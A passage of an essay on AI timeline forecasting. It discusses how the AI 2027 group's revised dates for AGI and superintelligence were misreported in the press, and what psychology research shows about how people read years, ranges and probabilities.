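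The evidence is uncertain, however. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. At the low end, AI's contribution would be well below 1.7 and the model's failure much less clear. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion, and their new forecasts still rely partly on that model.

Allowing for errors in the model didn't help the forecasters either, because Halstead's August adjustment moved probability only towards later dates and the surprise was towards earlier ones. The wide range in Kokotajlo's January forecast for TED-AI has held up better than the median. The 80% interval began in 2027, and the group now thinks TED-AI might well arrive that year, which is near the early end of the range but still inside it.

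### From next year's test scores to superintelligence

Some forecasters have earned trust on short-run questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the superforecasters on the institute's panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. Such forecasters have stayed accurate over several years of questions about world politics. It is natural to give more weight to their dates for AGI too.

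The 2025 survey suggests that this kind of record is less useful than it looks. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better on the AI benchmarks, but the difference could have been chance. Both groups forecast the year about equally well, so the results are no reason to prefer either group's date for HLMI.

This can happen because people with very different timelines may expect the same test scores. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree largely about how informative benchmark results are about progress towards HLMI. If one forecaster expects superintelligence in 2030 and another expects it in 2060, but both gave a certain score an 80% chance, then seeing that score doesn't change the relative odds of their views. Both may deserve credit for understanding benchmarks even though at least one of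 them is badly wrong about superintelligence.

Forecasts of superintelligence also depend on steps that no one has observed. In January Lifland moved his model's date for the automated coder about a year and a half later because he distrusted the model. He moved its date for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. These adjustments shortened the gap between the two milestones by about three years. He may be right, but a record of forecasting benchmarks or elections doesn't show whether he is good at judging that gap.

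Short-run evidence is most useful where the rival views predict different things. For example, people who expect an intelligence explosion predicted a sharp rise in the speed at which AI improves AI research, and most sceptics did not. That is why METR's report moved the AI Futures Project's dates so far, when a year of benchmark results had barely separated the two camps. The report is strong evidence about SAR, but there are still no outcomes against which to score anyone's range for the step from SAR to TED-AI, which Tadepalli expects to be slow, or for the further step to superintelligence.

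## What readers understand from a year, a range or a percentage

A forecaster can publish a well-judged probability distribution and still have most readers misunderstand it. This happened with *AI 2027*, whose title named a year earlier than any of its authors' median forecasts. Many journalists and critics took 2027 as the group's firm prediction, and within nine months some of them were reporting that the group had postponed it. In November 2026 the group announced a return to 2027. Psychologists have tested how people interpret uncertain numbers on other subjects, and their results help explain the confusion.

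### A year in the title and a median in a footnote

Kokotajlo had the final say on the date in AI 2027, because the team wanted the scenario to represent one person's view instead of a compromise. By publication, 2027 was only his most likely year, and his co-authors' medians were later than his, but the team kept the date.

Lifland has since said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between their views. He thinks a scenario can use the most likely year if that year falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about the choice. Alexander described the story as faster than about four in five futures, which puts 2027 near the 20th percentile, just inside that range.

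The second test is harder to judge because Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues told readers different things in different places. The statements below come from *AI 2027*, the launch post at Astral Codex Ten and the AI Futures Project's *About Us*.

| Where | What the authors told readers |
|---|---|
| Title | 2027, with no qualification |
| Opening of the foreword | The scenario is their "best guess" |
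| Further down the foreword | It shows "one of many possible futures", and their goal is "predictive accuracy" |
| First footnote | Their median date for AGI is somewhat later, and the scenario is close to their mode |
| Launch post | Kokotajlo's median is 2028, and other members' medians fall in the later 2020s or early 2030s |
| "About" page, in notes on a role-playing exercise | April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction" |

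The phrase "best guess" has a footnote explaining what the authors actually expected. Readers who didn't click on it would have assumed the authors thought AGI would arrive in 2027, since that is what people normally mean by a best guess. The statement on the "About" page is more revealing, but probably far fewer people saw it. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, eight months past the date up to which the authors were confident in their forecast.

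*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that speaks only for its author, appeared in April 2025, the same month as the scenario. The reviewer pointed out that forecasts on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold had the same shape as the AI 2027 group's, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. He expected people to look back on the scenario as too fast, largely because they would confuse the most likely year with the median. He put this prediction on record, and wished the group had done so more visibly than in a footnote.

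### How a revised forecast became a postponement

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that AI was moving somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, responded with a post marked "BREAKING". *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry and felt misled. Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario by name, and Marcus thought it had shaped national policy.

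Marcus had been more careful when the scenario came out, writing that it was conceivable but very unlikely to unfold exactly as described. Its authors would have accepted that, and they list him as a pre-publication reviewer, though reviewing the text did not mean agreeing with it. In the later post he went much further, writing that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". Kokotajlo's change of mind does not support that claim. In January 2026 he still gave a 28% chance of TED-AI before the term ends. Marcus was right that Kokotajlo no longer thought AGI more likely than not this decade, but he treated "probably later" as "certainly later". Others had made a similar mistake when they read "possibly 2027" as a definite date.

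The newspapers followed in January, after the group released a new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of the Guardian's story, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The title of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) presents the revision almost as a real delay, although changing a forecast does not give anyone more time.

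The business magazine Inc made the largest error. The text that circulated under its headline, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opens by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AIs don't become superhuman researchers until September 2027, and they kill most people in mid-2030 in only one of the two endings. The article then gives his new forecast as superintelligence in 2034, which is a different event from the end of the world.

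How large the delay looks depends entirely on which figures a journalist sets side by side.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
| The comparison in the Inc text | 2027, for the end of the world | 2034, for superintelligence | 7 years |

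A story based on either of the first two rows would have been fair, because the forecast had moved by more than the nine months that had passed.

### The correction and the complaint about the title

On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction that grouped the mistakes by type and named the publications that had made each one. The group said the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that it had been confident about 2027. It also said the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror had compared the old most likely year with a newer figure of a different kind.

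That newer figure was a strange choice for a headline. The date on the group's website came from a single run of its model, with every input set to its middle value. Such a date can differ a good deal from the median of many runs with varied inputs, and it leaves out the adjustments that forecasters make when they don't fully trust a model. The inputs shown were also Lifland's, although four newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

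Lifland told AXRP that his name had been right next to the graphs. Journalists still credited the figures to Kokotajlo, probably because he is better known. The group gave up on the label and changed the default display to Kokotajlo's inputs. It also added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. These changes seem sensible, but the group made them after most of the audience had left.

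Some people who share the group's worries blame the title. Yudkowsky wrote that he had disapproved of it because it would attract attention in 2025 but lose the group credibility in 2027, and more cautious people would lose credibility too. He hadn't complained at the time, and Kokotajlo replied that the group would probably have picked another title if he had. Kokotajlo had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" for a while, until colleagues persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the number 27.

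Some defenders of the title "AI 2027" think that a version without a year would have reached far fewer people, and that anyone who believes in a short timeline should say so loudly, so that others can prepare and hold them to it. Another defender doubts that the choice of year matters much. He or she argues that nobody will criticize the title if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have prevented the criticism.

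Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of cases, and that its name drew more attention to the date than the authors had anticipated. He thinks many readers rightly moved towards believing that AGI could come quickly, but others fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't any author's median estimate. He was also disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios people wrote, although the group had offered $2,500 for each one that met its standard.

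The critics are right about the newspapers' first mistake. AI 2027 has a year in its title, describes its story as a best guess and names predictive accuracy as its goal, so it isn't very surprising that people read it as a prediction. A different title would not have prevented the other mistakes, because journalists would still have had to distinguish a mode from a median and Lifland's inputs from Kokotajlo's.

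### "After all" and "as soon as next year"

The supposed delay didn't last. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues titled their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The text under that title is much more careful. It gives the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, leaves the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, and includes a warning that it was written in a hurry and may contain modelling errors. The only hedge in the title is "looks like". The title's last two words also imply that the group had once predicted 2027 and then withdrawn the prediction, an account the group had spent January correcting. Someone who read only the headlines would have seen 2027, then 2034, then 2027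 again, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030 and then came back.

Nine days later the military news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a story whose full headline included the claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This is a very common way to report a distribution, and it is almost impossible to get wrong, because "as soon as" gives only the early end of a range and "may" removes any commitment to it. The wording would be equally true if the experts put the chance at 3%, 35% or 65%, though a defence ministry would need to respond very differently to each.

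In January, Kokotajlo's distribution gave TED-AI a 10% chance of arriving by some point in 2027. An editor could truthfully have printed "AI may match top experts as soon as next year" on the day that others printed "AI expert delays timeline", because both headlines describe the same distribution. The first uses a date from the early tail, and the second uses one from somewhere near the middle.

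Stating the probability along with the date would prevent most confusion about how likely the forecast is. "A one in ten chance by the end of next year" still fits in a headline, and it can't be confused with an even chance. Experiments are needed to test whether the public would take it in.

### Precise and wrong, or vague and right

People often prefer a narrow estimate that is wrong to a wide one that contains the right answer. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to compare two estimates of US federal spending on education in 1987, $18–20 billion and $20–40 billion. Participants were told that the right answer was $22.5 billion. About four in five still thought the first estimate was better, although only the second contained that figure.

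Yaniv and Foster found that they could describe such choices fairly well with a simple formula, in which a lower score means a better estimate:

score = |t − m| / g + α ln g.

Here t is the true value, m is the middle of the range, g is its width, and α is the weight a person gives to precision. The first term penalizes error relative to the width of the range, and the second penalizes width. With α = 1, the narrow estimate of education spending is better because it scores 2.4, lower than the wide one's 3.4.

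The same formula gives a rough idea of how people might judge AI timelines afterwards. Suppose one forecaster names 2029 and another gives a range from the start of 2027 to the start of 2052. If TED-AI arrives in the middle of 2032, the single year scores

|2032.5 − 2029.5| / 1 + ln 1 = 3.0,

and the range scores

|2032.5 − 2039.5| / 25 + ln 25 ≈ 3.5.

The forecaster who named the wrong year scores better than the one whose range was right. Their scores are equal if TED-AI arrives at about the start of 2033, and the range scores better if it arrives later. A forecaster who names a single year could therefore miss by around three years and still look better than a colleague who admitted uncertainty.

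This extrapolates from questions about facts and may not hold for forecasts. The participants knew the answer when they chose, but officials have to decide whom to believe before anyone can see that the precise estimate is wrong. That probably makes precision even more tempting, but the experiment didn't test it. The participants also didn't have to act on the estimates. Someone who would lose money whenever the truth fell outside the range might well come to like wide ranges.

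### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some forecasters fear that giving a range makes them look uninformed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested for this effect, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, immigration or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others with a verbal warning that the true value could be higher or lower.

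People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range had little effect on trust. This suggests that forecasters would lose less trust by publishing an 80% interval than by writing "highly uncertain" beside a single year.

These experiments apply less well to AI timelines. Their figures described the present or the recent past, came from bodies whose job is to measure such things, and mostly had modest ranges. A range from 2027 to after 2050 is so wide that readers may take it as an admission of ignorance, as the policymaker in Ord's essay did. Trust must begin to fall sharply at some width, but the experiments don't show where.

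Readers can also mistake a range that expresses uncertainty for a description of what will happen. When Savelli and Joslyn (2013) showed people an 80% interval for a temperature as a bar on a chart, some of them took its two ends for the day's high and low. "AI will overtake people between 2027 and 2050" is easy to misread in the same way, because it sounds like a gradual change that lasts 23 years. "AI will overtake people at some point between 2027 and 2050, but we don't know when" is longer but much harder to misread.

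### Decisions, false alarms and the word "likely"

Most planners mainly need to know whether a probability leads to better decisions than a prediction without one. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked students to run a road maintenance service. Each winter night the students chose whether to pay to salt the roads. If they didn't and the roads froze, they lost several times the cost of salting. Students who saw the chance of freezing as well as the forecast temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only the temperature.

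The task resembles planning for AI, where it also makes sense to prepare once the chance is high enough. People without training in statistics can evidently use a percentage this way, at least roughly.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used a similar task to study the "cry wolf" effect, which Yudkowsky and Ord fear will follow if a named year passes without the predicted event. The students received advice on when to salt the roads, with more or fewer false alarms. A false alarm rate far above the usual level led to slightly worse decisions. Adding a probability to the advice made the students more willing to follow it and improved their decisions. If this carries over to AI forecasts, *AI 2027* would have protected its credibility better by printing a probability next to the year than by choosing a later year.

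I doubt these results carry over to AGI, though. The students faced many nights in a row and saw how each one turned out, so they could learn how often ice follows a 30% forecast. AGI arrives only once, and a minister who ignores a 20% chance of it and sees nothing happen has learned almost nothing about whether the 20% was sound. One false alarm about superintelligence might also damage trust more than a dozen about frost, because people have no record of successful forecasts to set against it. I would therefore trust the weather results as evidence that people can act on a percentage, but much less as evidence that a forecaster's reputation would survive if 2027 passed without AGI.

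Forecasters who dislike numbers often use words instead. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's correction suggested that the group adopt a fixed vocabulary, in which each word stands for a stated range of probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already uses one in its reports, where "very likely" means a chance above 90%.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how 25 samples of the public in 24 countries understood the IPCC's probability phrases. People read the phrases as much closer to 50% than the IPCC's scientists intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability than its official definition and "very unlikely" a higher one. The pattern was much the same in all 17 languages. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought people's interpretations closer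 to the intended meaning and helped them tell the phrases apart.

AI forecasters have no agreed definitions for words like "likely", so the problem must be worse for them. When Amodei wrote that powerful AI would "almost certainly" come by 2030, many readers probably took him to mean something well short of certainty. When Lifland and colleagues call SAR "likely" in 2027, one reader may take it to mean 55% and another 85%. The result about the IPCC's wording should apply to AI forecasts better than the other results do, because it concerns how people interpret words, and because the IPCC's statements also describe a distant and unrepeatable future.

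In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) gave American adults forecasts that placed human-level AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, then asked them about jobs and government policy. The date made little difference to support for measures such as retraining workers or guaranteeing an income. The public's response to *AI 2027* may therefore have depended less on the year than its authors or critics suppose. But all the forecasts in the experiment were single dates, and the participants were members of the public. Officials who must decide whether a one in ten chance justifies spending money could react quite differently, and the choice between a year, a range and a percentage may matter much more to them.
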